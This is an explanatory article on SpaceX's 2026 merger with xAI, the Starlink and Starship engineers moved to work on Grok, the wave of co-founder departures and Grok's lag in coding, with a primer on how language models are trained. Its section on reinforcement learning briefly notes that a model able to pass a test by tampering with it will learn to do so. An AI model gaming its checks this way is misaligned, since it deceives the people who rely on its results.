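# The SpaceX and Starlink Engineers Moved to Work on Grok in 2026

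## What are SpaceX, xAI and Grok, and how did they become one company?

SpaceX is an American company that builds rockets and runs a satellite internet service called Starlink. It has also developed artificial intelligence since February 2026. Its AI division makes a family of language models (programs that produce text and computer code) and a chatbot, both called Grok. In June 2026 Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX and runs it, said that dozens of its best satellite and rocket engineers were giving much of their time to these models, which trailed those of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The engineers did not change employers, because SpaceX had bought xAI, the company that created Grok, less than five months earlier.

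### The rocket company and the AI company

Musk started SpaceX in 2002 to one day colonise Mars, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). The company mostly puts satellites into orbit. SpaceX claims in the prospectus for its stock market listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that it has launched more than 80% of all mass sent into orbit each year since 2023. Its main rocket is Falcon 9, whose first stage lands after a flight and is reused.

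Many of the satellites are SpaceX's own. Starlink sells internet access through about 9,600 of them in low orbit, and had 10.3 million subscribers at the end of March 2026. It brings in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. Starship, the other programme Musk took engineers from, is a much larger rocket that SpaceX wants to make fully reusable, including the upper stage. The next generation of Starlink satellites depends on it. Starship first flew in 2023 and is still in development. By June 2026 it had made 12 test flights, and SpaceX expected it to start carrying payloads to orbit later in the year.

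Musk founded xAI in 2023. Condon and O'Brien (2026) write in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* that he had helped to found OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and built a competitor partly because he disliked what it had become. xAI's official purpose is to build a "truth-seeking" AI that helps humanity understand the universe. It released the first Grok model in November 2023. In March 2025 it bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, in an all-share deal that Fortune (2026) put at $33 billion. Grok can reach users through X and draw on the roughly 350 million posts made there each day. SpaceX counted 117 million people who used Grok's AI features in the month to 31 March 2026.

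xAI's other asset was its data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, which go by the name Colossus. It got the first group of machines running in 122 days, inside the shell of an old factory. The industry norm for a new site of 100 megawatts is about two years.

### The merger and the case for it

On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX had bought xAI. SpaceX paid 0.1433 of its own shares for each xAI share, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the deal, reports that it valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. These valuations deserve some caution because Musk controlled both companies and no independent buyer tested the price of xAI. SpaceX accounts for the merger as one between entities under common control.

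Musk's stated reason for the merger was to put data centres in orbit. AI needs a lot of electricity, power grids on Earth are short of it, and a satellite in the right orbit has sunlight almost all the time. He estimated that space would be the cheapest place to do AI computing within two or three years. The plan is to launch solar-powered satellites that carry AI chips, radiate away their heat and send their results down through Starlink. SpaceX has applied to the US communications regulator for permission, TechInformed reported, and expects to begin launching in 2028 at the earliest. Its long-term target is to add 100 gigawatts of computing capacity a year, which it estimates would require lifting about a million tonnes into orbit annually. By March 2026 it had lifted about 7,400 tonnes in total. SpaceX warned investors that the idea relies on unproven technology and may never make money.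 Others in the industry also doubt it, including Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told Condon and O'Brien that he would be surprised if data centres moved from land to low orbit.

Sceptics explained the merger more simply, saying that xAI needed SpaceX's money. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. The prospectus supports this explanation. In 2025 the AI business, including X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, while Starlink's division made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. Both explanations could be true, and Musk may well believe in orbital computing. But the first satellite for it was at least two years away, and the AI business was already short of cash.

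### The listing, Cursor and the new names

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June 2026. Reports still disagree about how much the company raised, with some giving $75 billion and others $85 billion or a little more. Most of the gap comes from a second batch of shares. SpaceX first sold 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, which makes $75 billion. It also gave the banks running the sale a 30-day option to buy up to 83,333,333 more at the same price, a standard arrangement called a greenshoe. The banks used all of it, and SpaceX gave the new total as about $85.7 billion in *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), dated 15 June. Some later reports leave out the second batch, including Hong (2026), which gave the figure as $75 billion in *‘It will inherit your thoughts’* in August.

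Even then, the figures don't quite match, because all 638,888,888 shares at $135 each come to $86.25 billion, not $85.7 billion. SpaceX described the $85.7 billion as gross proceeds, meaning the total before fees, but its prospectus had listed the same number as its estimate of *net* proceeds if the banks used their whole option. Most likely, $75 billion is the first batch before fees and $85.7 billion is both batches after fees.

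The next purchase, of Cursor, followed within days. Cursor is an AI coding tool made by the San Francisco company Anysphere, which is itself usually called Cursor. In April SpaceX had secured the right either to buy the company for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for the two companies' joint work, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) described the deal as part of an effort to catch up with rivals in coding tools. On 16 June SpaceX said in a filing, covered in WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026), that it would go ahead with the purchase, and it paid in shares. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to Verdict.

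Grok kept its name while the AI division's name changed. xAI became SpaceXAI in May 2026. In early October, Musk said it would become SpaceXSI, after President Donald Trump had called for people to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*).

### How a language model is made

Whether a rocket engineer can improve Grok depends on what the work involves. A language model such as Grok consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure that uses them to predict how a text will continue. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are fragments often about as long as a short word. Engineers choose the procedure and the number of parameters, and training sets the parameters' values.

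The first and largest stage is pre-training. The model receives a passage from a huge stock of text and code and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly, so that the model would have given the actual next token a higher probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, so a probability of 1% scores 4.6 and one of 50% scores 0.7. Over trillions of tokens, these corrections teach the model grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

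After pre-training, a model contains a lot of knowledge but isn't much use as an assistant. If asked a question, it may continue with five more, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Developers address this in post-training, where they train the model on examples of good answers written by people. People also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, and developers often train a second model to predict these judgements so that it can grade answers in bulk. AI companies call the staff who write, grade and correct this material a human data team. If the team's standards are careless or inconsistent, that also affects what the model learns.

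Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, something scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the better ones more likely. The score can come from a human grader, a model that imitates one, or an automatic check, such as whether an equation balances or a program runs. The method is powerful, but it rewards whatever the scorer measures. If a model can pass a test by tampering with it, reinforcement learning will teach it to do that. Much of the skill is in building tasks and scorers that are hard to cheat.

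All of this takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips called GPUs. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed for pre-training at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are those the model uses for each token. Take an invented case, a model that uses a trillion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. It needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs, each capable in theory of 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in 14 days if every chip worked flat out.

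No cluster reaches its full theoretical power, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and with so many chips some are always failing. Utilisation is the share of the theoretical power that goes into useful training. The invented run takes five weeks at 40% utilisation and ten at 20%, so a company with more chips than its rivals can still train more slowly.

Running the finished model for users, called inference, also takes GPUs, which are then unavailable for training the next model. The price of compute reflects its scarcity. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus.

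### Why coding became the prize

Chatbots made language models famous, but by 2026 much of the money was in coding agents, AI systems that write software over many steps with little supervision. They read the existing code, make a change, run it, look at the errors and try again. Verdict described coding as a lucrative market for AI when it reported the Cursor deal. That is partly because of how models are trained. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests quickly and at almost no cost, which gives reinforcement learning a clear score. Such a score is much harder to get for a legal opinion or marketing copy. Models therefore improved fast at programming, and customers could see for themselves whether the product worked.

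The commercial case for coding agents is just as strong. An agent that spends an hour on a fault in a large program uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question, and AI companies commonly charge business customers by the token. The customers are mostly firms that use the agents every working day and already pay programmers well, so even a large bill can look small beside the wages.

SpaceX gave investors much the same account of why it wanted Cursor, and added that it expected data from the tool's users to improve Grok's training. The data shows what programmers asked for, which suggestions they rejected and how they arrived at a version that worked. Cursor wanted chips, and when the purchase closed, it told its customers that it would now have access to the largest fleet of GPUs in the world.

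## What was announced in June 2026, and who moved?

On Sunday 28 June 2026, sixteen days after SpaceX's shares began trading, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX's AI models and tools were improving much faster, mainly because dozens of top Starlink and Starship engineers were putting a lot of their time into AI. This wording follows a Chinese paraphrase in Eastmoney's *太空人做“硅基人”* (2026), an article from the news agency Cailian Press. Musk's own English may have been a little stronger or weaker, so "a lot of their time" is only a rough guide to how much the engineers were working on AI.

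### The other claims of 28 June

Musk also said that Grok 4.5, the next version, had entered private testing at SpaceX and at Tesla, the electric car company he runs. According to AskFuzz (2026), a news aggregator relaying reports from NDTV Profit, Grok 4.5 consisted of V9, a foundation model (one that has only been pre-trained) with 1.5 trillion parameters, plus extra training on data from Cursor. Earlier updates had pointed to a public release in mid-June, so the model was already late.

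Musk thought Grok 4.5 could rival Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's strongest models. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model* also reports this claim. The comparison relied on internal evaluations, and the first testers worked for companies that Musk runs. Nobody outside those companies had published benchmark results. Musk added that reinforcement learning was still improving the model and that Grok Build was "getting better every day". Grok Build is a coding harness, software that lets a model open files, run programs and read the results.

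He said that Cursor's engineers were helping to develop a new foundation model, which used some of Cursor's training data. It isn't clear from Cailian Press's account whether he meant V9 or a successor. These engineers were helping in addition to those from Starlink and Starship, and did not yet work for SpaceX, since its purchase of Cursor took effect only in August.

In the boldest part of the announcement, Musk wrote that SpaceX would release a new "completely-trained-from-scratch" model every month for the rest of 2026. AI companies often make a new version by giving an existing pre-trained model more post-training, which is usually much cheaper than training from scratch because it doesn't repeat pre-training.

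The rule of thumb for training compute gives a rough idea of what a monthly release would take. Suppose a model of V9's size used all 1.5 trillion parameters for each token and trained on 20 trillion tokens, a figure invented for this example. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs at 40% utilisation would need about 52 days to train it. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which shortens the run in proportion, and a company with enough chips can train several models at once. A monthly release was therefore possible in principle, but SpaceX would need to keep many GPUs busy and have people ready to fix whatever stopped them.

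### Reassigned, or giving time?

Some coverage made the arrangement sound firmer than Musk had. For example, Cailian Press paraphrases Musk as writing that the engineers were putting a lot of time into AI, but later says in its own words that SpaceX had dispatched them to overhaul Grok. Its headline describes them as improving Grok "comprehensively".

Giving time to AI is different from being reassigned to it. An engineer whom SpaceX reassigns gets a new manager and stops doing the old job. An engineer who gives a lot of time to AI may still spend two days a week on satellites, report to the same manager and go back when needed for a launch. The amount of work therefore depends on each engineer's hours as well as the number of engineers. Twenty-four engineers at half their time would do the work of 12 full-time staff, while 90 who had moved over completely would do the work of 90. "Dozens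 of engineers" and "a lot of their time" could describe either case, so these phrases leave it unclear how much Grok gained or Starlink lost.

The second change is from "AI" to "Grok". Musk wrote about AI models and tools in general, so his description would cover an engineer who fixed the network in a Memphis data centre or one who made Grok Build more reliable, though neither would have helped train the model.

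AskFuzz's report also says, without giving a source, that Grok 4.5 was being tested on actual rocket trajectories and vehicle manufacturing workflows. Musk reportedly announced only that testing had begun at the two companies.

Musk did not name the engineers, give an exact number, or say whether any had moved full-time, how long the arrangement would last or which tasks they had taken on. It is also unclear whether his "dozens" included the SpaceX managers who had already taken jobs in the AI business. "Top" was his own description of the engineers. He had a motive to make the effort sound large, since SpaceX's shares had fallen sharply the week before. That is a reason to treat the number with care, but little reason to doubt that SpaceX engineers were working on AI, because reporters had been finding them doing so since the spring.

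### The people with names

The best evidence about individuals comes from two internal documents. The first, which reporters saw in April, is a memo that Michael Nicolls, the senior vice president of Starlink, sent that month to reorganise xAI's engineering teams. Business Insider reported in *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* that Nicolls had by then become president of xAI, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the change. The other appointments come from the memo itself.

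Nicolls told staff that xAI was behind its competitors, and he put two more SpaceX managers in charge of important parts of the company. Matt Monson, director of Starlink software, took over data. Daniel Dueri, whose LinkedIn profile listed him as director of software engineering at SpaceX, took over compute infrastructure. Dueri had until some time in June, because Nicolls planned to significantly improve the training performance of xAI's compute within two months.

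Business Insider referred to all three men's SpaceX jobs in the present tense and wrote that Monson would "also" be leading data at xAI. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they kept their SpaceX jobs when they took on the xAI work. If so, the arrangement Musk described in June, with SpaceX people dividing their time, already existed among xAI's senior managers in April.

The second document is a note from Monday 8 June, four days before SpaceX's shares began trading. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reports that the note named Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer who had joined SpaceX in 2021, as head of the human data team. The team included hundreds of experts who trained Grok in subjects from finance to science. Garabedian replaced Diego Pasini, whom Bloomberg called a "college-aged engineer" and who had been at the company for a year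 and a half. The Daily Tribune, a Philippine newspaper, says Pasini led the team for all of that time, which looks like a misreading of how long he had been at the company.

Of the four appointments, Garabedian's is the most closely tied to what Grok learns, because his team supplies examples for post-training. The Daily Tribune reported that at Starlink he had worked on deployments in Ukraine, customer operations and bringing Grok into the customer support system. His new job was largely to manage people rather than rewrite training code, in a part of the business where hiring had slowed and staff were leaving.

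| Person | Job at SpaceX | New job in the AI business | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Nicolls | Senior vice president, Starlink | President | By April 2026 | Business Insider |
| Matt Monson | Director of Starlink software | Head of data | April 2026 | Business Insider |
| Daniel Dueri | Director of software engineering | Head of compute infrastructure | April 2026 | Business Insider |
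| Jack Garabedian | Starlink engineer | Head of the human data team | 8 June 2026 | Bloomberg |

The April memo also put Jake Palmer in charge of physical infrastructure. He is not in the table because Business Insider did not identify him as a SpaceX employee, though he sometimes looks like a fifth transfer because his name appears beside Dueri's.

Other engineers also came, but their titles were not published. People with knowledge of the matter told Business Insider that staff from SpaceX and Tesla had come to xAI's office in Palo Alto, California, to help with the reorganisation. They did not say how many came, and "help" could mean anything from reviewing other people's work to writing code. Of the people described in the earlier reporting, these staff most closely match the group Musk described in June, and some may well have been the same people.

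### Who ran the training

None of the four took charge of pre-training or reinforcement learning. In April those jobs went to other people, several of them with long experience in AI. Devendra Chaplot, who had joined xAI only in March after working at Facebook and the AI start-up Thinking Machines, took charge of pre-training. Aditya Gupta took charge of post-training and reinforcement learning. Aman Madaan took charge of what Nicolls called the model factory, meaning the data pipelines, workflows and other tools that the training teams use.

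Coding had its own post-training lead, Beibin Li, formerly of Microsoft and Meta. Manuel Kroiss, the co-founder who had led Grok's coding work, had recently left, and Nicolls chose an AI researcher rather than a software manager from Starlink to train Grok to write code. He chose Xuhui Jia, who had come from Google DeepMind, and Yukun Zhu for image and video models.

Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg took charge of the products built on the models. xAI had hired them from Cursor in March, before SpaceX made its deal with Cursor, so they did not arrive through the purchase. FinTech Weekly's *The Two Engineers Who Scaled Cursor to $2 Billion* presented their hiring as a sign of what Musk wanted xAI to become, since they had built AI tools that hundreds of thousands of professional programmers used every day.

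The SpaceX managers ran the overall business and much of what training depends on, namely data, computing power and, from June, the human graders, while AI specialists decided how the models learned. Later changes continued this pattern, with executives from the rocket and satellite businesses replacing several data centre leaders, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*. The managers' moves don't establish where the dozens of engineers under them went, but it would be odd if most of them had joined pre-training research under Chaplot when their former bosses were running data and compute.

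### How much of it was new in June

Much of what Musk announced had begun months earlier. In March he wrote on X that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" and compared this to a process Tesla had gone through (Fortune, 2026). Nicolls, the other managers and the visitors in Palo Alto were all in place by April. The work with Cursor also began in April, according to Semafor.

The history of Grok 4.5 also suggests that the engineers started early. V9 finished training in late May, a month before the posts, so any Starlink or Starship engineer who helped with its pre-training must have been at work by then. Engineers who arrived in June could have affected only the later stages of Grok 4.5 and the software around it. Musk also described the speed-up he credited to the engineers as already happening, which makes it unlikely that they had just started.

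The monthly schedule, the mention of Starship and the number of people were all new on 28 June. Starship was new because three of the four named managers came from Starlink and the fourth, Dueri, had a general software job at SpaceX. Before June, reporters had named a few managers and mentioned some visiting engineers, and "dozens" of top people is probably more than that.

The announcement was also new because Musk made it himself. Until then, the public had learned of the transfers mostly from leaked memos and unnamed staff, and SpaceX had little reason to draw attention to them while it prepared to sell shares. Most likely, SpaceX began lending people to the AI business in the spring, the group had grown considerably by late June, and Musk then presented it to his new shareholders as a reason to expect better models.

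## Why was Grok behind its rivals?

By the time Musk credited the Starlink and Starship engineers with speeding up SpaceX's AI work, he and Nicolls had both admitted that Grok trailed its rivals. The cause was more disputed, and it matters because engineers from a satellite business can fix only some of the things that hold back a language model.

A shortage of chips was probably not why Grok was behind. The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) reported that Colossus had more than 200,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, making it one of the largest training clusters in the world. In May, SpaceX also agreed to rent GPUs to Anthropic, one of the companies it was trying to catch, which it would be unlikely to do if a lack of chips were holding Grok back.

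### Staff who preferred Claude

Grok's lag was most embarrassing in coding. xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to write software with Grok, but some SpaceX engineers were slow to use it for technical work because rival tools were better, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026). Some xAI employees were writing code with other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. Bloomberg cited unnamed sources and gave no numbers, so this could have been a few people or most of the staff. Programmers also tend to stay with tools they know, though these employees had more reason than any outside customer to try Grok.

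The Financial Times reported in March that Grok's chatbot and coding system had failed to catch on with paying users and companies, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Musk orders new cuts in xAI after coding failure*.

Some of the engineers Musk later sent to work on Grok may therefore have been avoiding it in the spring. That could have helped them improve it, since engineers who have used both Grok and Claude for real work can say where Grok falls short.

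Musk told a conference in March that "Grok is currently behind in coding", according to Futurism's *Back to One*, which cites Business Insider. He joined late, by video, from a company meeting on the same problem. He expected to catch up with competitors and overtake them by about the middle of the year, according to Gizmodo's *Ahead of the SpaceX IPO, xAI Has Now Shed All 11*. The Next Web reported him as saying that xAI's coding tools did not work, which is harsher than his quoted words. Grok 4.5 was still in private testing when he posted about the engineers on 28 June.

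### The co-founders leave

Musk started xAI with 11 other people, most of whom had worked at Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, Microsoft or OpenAI. All 11 had left by the end of March 2026, eight of them since January. The dates and circumstances below come mainly from *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) for the first six, and from The Next Web and *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026) for most of the others.

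| Co-founder | Left | Role or reported circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Mid-2024 | Oversaw infrastructure; went to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | February 2025 | Former Google engineer |
| Igor Babuschkin | August 2025 | Chief engineer; started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | January 2026 | Left for health reasons |
| Tony Wu | 9 February 2026 | Led the reasoning team |
| Jimmy Ba | 10 February 2026 | Led research and safety |
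| Toby Pohlen | About 27 February 2026 | Led the Macrohard project for 16 days |
| Zihang Dai | Week of 9 March 2026 | Senior member of the technical staff |
| Guodong Zhang | 12 March 2026 | Took the blame for the coding product |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 2026 | Led Grok's coding work |
| Ross Nordeen | 27 March 2026 | One of Musk's closest deputies |

Pohlen's departure date is an estimate. Musk presented him on 11 February as the head of Macrohard, a project to build AI agents that could do the work of a software company, and Il Sole 24 Ore reports that he left after 16 days. Macrohard was then reportedly paused, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

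The sources disagree about who had run pre-training. Il Sole 24 Ore names Zhang, and The Next Web names Kroiss. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) and Babu describe Zhang as the head of image generation. Zhang and Kroiss may have held the job at different times, but either way xAI lost a head of pre-training that spring.

Ba, one of the 11, co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a method for deciding how far to adjust each of a model's parameters at every step of training. The Next Web counted more than 95,000 citations of the paper. He resigned after tension within the technical team over demands to improve the models' performance, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Consolidates xAI Operations Amid Co-Founder Departures and Cultural Realignment* (2026).

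It is hard to say how many of the 11 Musk pushed out. Kosic, Babuschkin and Yang seem to have left by choice. Musk presented the February exits as partly his own doing. He wrote that reorganising xAI had "required parting ways with some people", and told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. Zhang resigned, but only after Musk had blamed him for the coding product and taken away his main duties. Wayt writes in *The Risk of the Muskiverse's Steady Turnover* that this is common at Musk's companies, where Musk fires some people and makes others so miserable that they quit.

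### The wider exodus

In May The Information reported that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok's models had left since SpaceX bought xAI in February. That count doesn't include the co-founders who also left. It came from several people with knowledge of the moves and combined layoffs, firings and resignations without a breakdown.

Other reports indicate that some staff were dismissed and others quit. Business Insider reported that xAI cut parts of the teams behind Macrohard and Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, and later several recruiters. In March the Financial Times wrote that "fixers" from SpaceX and Tesla had audited xAI's staff and dismissed several whose work they judged inadequate. According to Babu, the same newspaper described researchers who quit because they were burnt out by Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands or had better offers from rivals.

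Meta had hired at least 11 of xAI's researchers and engineers since February and Thinking Machines Lab at least seven, while Anthropic had hired at least two during the year, according to *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit For Meta* (Ashraf, 2026), a summary of The Information's report. So about 20 of the people who left were good enough for other leading AI companies. xAI may have dismissed some of them, but it's unlikely that most of those who left were weak staff.

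xAI had about 200 researchers late in 2025, Ashraf adds. Fifty departures would be a quarter of that, though the comparison is rough because the 50 include engineers as well as researchers.

AI companies often lose prominent people. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported in August that Thinking Machines had lost four co-founders within a year, and that in July Google had lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. But xAI lost every co-founder except Musk, most of them in one quarter. Nolan had already called the scale of the exits unusual in February, when only six had left.

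The most serious loss may have been in pre-training. By mid-May the team had shrunk to a handful of people, according to Briefs' *Musk's Newly Renamed SpaceXAI Has Lost Over 50 Researchers Since February* (2026), which also relied on The Information. V9, the foundation model behind Grok 4.5, finished training later that month. A very small team can therefore finish a large training run, at least with other staff looking after the machines and the data. But some of the people who planned the run had probably left before it finished. If so, their departure would hurt V9 less than later models, which the few who remained would have to design.

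### Why the newcomers could not replace the leavers

More than 50 people, many of them full-time researchers, stopped working on Grok's models. The "dozens" of SpaceX engineers who joined the AI effort were not direct replacements, because their experience was in satellites and rockets and they spent part of their time on AI in general.

In pre-training, for example, researchers have to decide how much code, mathematics and ordinary text to put in the training material, and what size and shape the model should have. They test these choices on small models and use the results to estimate how a much larger one will behave. The estimate can be wrong, and the error may only become clear after weeks of expensive computing. People learn to make such judgements largely by watching training runs go wrong, which even an excellent satellite software engineer has usually never had the chance to do.

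The people who left also took what they knew about Grok itself, such as which experiments had failed and why someone had filtered the data in a certain way. Newcomers can recover some of this from notes and code, but even an experienced AI researcher such as Chaplot, the new head of pre-training, would need time to do so.

Some of the staff who left were dismissed in March by auditors who had come from SpaceX and Tesla. It isn't known whether any of these auditors were among the engineers Musk praised in June, but employees who had watched colleagues lose their jobs might not have seen the next group from SpaceX as help.

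SpaceX's engineers had one advantage over outside researchers in that Musk already employed them. Moving them across from Starlink was much faster than competing with Meta for researchers. xAI was having trouble hiring, and its recruiters went back to candidates it had rejected, often with better financial terms. Musk also apologised on X to rejected candidates.

### One reorganisation after another

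xAI's staff were not against SpaceX at first. When engineers in Palo Alto learned of the merger on 2 February they cheered, and a few changed their profile pictures to show themselves as astronauts, according to Business Insider's *The pressure is ramping up at Elon Musk's AI startup*.

Nine days later Musk divided the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot and its voice product, coding, Imagine and Macrohard. He told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). The audits and dismissals followed, and on 12 March Musk said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations up.

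In April Nicolls reorganised the engineering teams again, with immediate effect. In a memo blunter than Musk's post, he called xAI "clearly behind" the competition and described the training performance of its computers as "embarrassingly low". He wanted to catch up as quickly as possible. He also told staff that the company was working on job titles that better described their work.

Even under the new structure, the leaders of the teams for coding, Grok's voice product and world models (systems that learn to predict how a scene will change) left in early May, Ashraf reports. She doesn't name them, so it is unclear whether they included anyone Nicolls had appointed a few weeks before.

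Musk was also involved day to day. According to Business Insider, over about six months he ran a huge group chat that was active at all hours, ordered product changes, moved engineers between tasks and set up "war rooms" to speed up development. At times dozens of people reported directly to him. Current and former employees said that leaders' roles had shrunk and projects changed quickly, and one called it a constant "fire drill".

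This way of working may suit a factory better than a research group. A change to an assembly line can show results the same day, but a decision about pre-training data may take months to show up in a finished model. If a company changes its teams every few weeks, the people who start an experiment may not be there to learn from it. But Musk's impatience had helped xAI before, most obviously in the fast construction of Colossus.

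### Were the foundations bad?

Musk blamed the way xAI had been built. He was preparing to sell shares in SpaceX, which had just bought xAI, so he had a reason to keep quiet, and that makes his admission somewhat more credible. According to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*, an investor letter later argued that, after the departures and his remark about rebuilding, SpaceX might need to check whether xAI's assets were still worth what its accounts showed.

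But Musk didn't say which foundations he meant, and the best evidence for his explanation comes from other people. Nicolls pointed to the computers' poor performance in training. He was new to the job and had some interest in making what he inherited look bad, but engineers can measure a cluster's training performance. The other specific fault was the quality of Grok's training data, which the March audit examined closely and treated as one cause of the lag in coding, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Futurism reports that xAI's own staff also worried about the data. Both outlets' accounts come from the same Financial Times report, so they are not independent.

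Together these two faults explain how a company with so many chips could have a weaker model. They also weaken The Next Web's argument that xAI's problems were with its organisation rather than its infrastructure, because xAI was using its machines badly.

Musk's explanation leaves out his own role. He founded xAI and ran it from the start, so if it was built badly, he was partly responsible.

This explanation gives the best reason to bring in SpaceX engineers. Some of them already did work similar to coordinating thousands of machines and moving large amounts of data reliably. In April, Nicolls put SpaceX managers in charge of data and compute, which also fits this explanation.

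### Did xAI lose too many people?

Former staff, reporters and outside critics put more weight on the departures and the turmoil. Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn, called xAI's work on foundation models a "complete train wreck" in an interview recorded on 17 June, 11 days before Musk's post about the engineers. He attributed this verdict to Musk, whose published words were much milder. Hoffman also said all the founders had left and xAI was on its "third restart", according to the transcript in Pioneers of AI's *Reid Hoffman says the AI race is not a cage match*. He didn't list the restarts, but February, March and April would make three.

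Hoffman invests in both OpenAI and Anthropic and sat on Microsoft's board, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*, notes that he has a stake in the positions he takes. His larger claim was that SpaceX was using its high share price to buy its way into AI, and that renting GPUs to Anthropic made it a more expensive version of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. That judgement about SpaceX's business doesn't explain why Grok wrote worse code than Claude.

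The departures probably didn't put Grok behind, given their timing. Only three of the 11 co-founders had left before 2026, and The Information's count of more than 50 departures begins in February. Grok was already behind in coding by early March, and a model in use then depended largely on work done in 2025. The departures explain much better why xAI struggled to recover. Musk's management may still have helped put Grok behind, since his demands on staff predated the merger and overwork could have hurt the models before it drove anyone out.

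SpaceX engineers could only partly solve this problem. They could deal with failing machines and slow data pipelines, which would give the remaining researchers more time for research. But they could not supply the missing experience in pre-training, and they might make more researchers leave. SatNews described a clash in February between xAI's exploratory research habits and the fixed milestones of the Starship and Starlink programmes. A researcher with an offer from Meta might understandably take it rather than get used to a rocket company's schedule.

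### Did xAI take coding seriously too late?

Claude had become a standard tool for programmers during 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI were selling coding agents to companies, while xAI was dividing its effort among a chatbot, image and video generation, voice, Macrohard and "companions", AI characters for users to talk to. Nolan cites a Financial Times report that the companions attracted less use than Musk wanted. In February, Musk praised a new version of Grok on X for rejecting the idea that the United States is on stolen land, which would matter little to a company choosing a coding tool.

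xAI hadn't ignored coding, since it had a product called Grok Code and a co-founder in charge of it. But it had few paying customers for it, so it got little of the kind of usage data that SpaceX later wanted from Cursor, and apparently not enough even from its own employees.

This explains why coding was the biggest concern and why Musk singled it out. It doesn't explain the idle computing power, or why Nicolls said the company was behind in general.

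Buying Cursor addressed Grok's late start more directly than transferring engineers did, because Cursor already had customers, data and people who knew how to build a coding product. Hoffman doubted even the purchase, saying that Cursor's best moment seemed to have passed. SpaceX's engineers could offer demanding work to test Grok on. They write software for rockets and satellites, where mistakes are expensive, and can tell when a program that looks right would fail in use. Their corrections could become training material if they used Grok instead of Claude.

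## What can rocket and satellite engineers add to a language model?

Training a large language model takes both research and the work of keeping tens of thousands of machines busy. Engineers who run a satellite network know a good deal about the machines but usually little about the research. Musk thinks their expertise carries over easily. Fortune (2026) reported that in August he told investors data centres were a "trivial problem" compared with his rocket engineers' daily work. But xAI had already built a data centre very fast and still trained slowly in it.

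The table gives a rough division of the work. In practice, systems engineers and AI researchers share most of these tasks.

| Task | What carries over from rockets and satellites | What takes experience with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Running the cluster | Most of it | Knowing which slowdowns come from the model's design |
| Networking | Most of it | Deciding how to split a model across chips |
| Recovering from faults | Most of it | Checking that a recovery method doesn't harm learning |
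| Data pipelines | Moving and storing data reliably | Choosing what the model should read |
| Human data | Managing people, checking quality, judging engineering answers | Knowing which examples the model lacks |
| Pre-training design | Little | Nearly all of it |
| Reinforcement learning | Building simulators and automatic tests | Keeping training stable |
| Evaluation | Statistics, and judging technical work | Choosing tests that predict how useful a model will be |

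### How little xAI got from its chips

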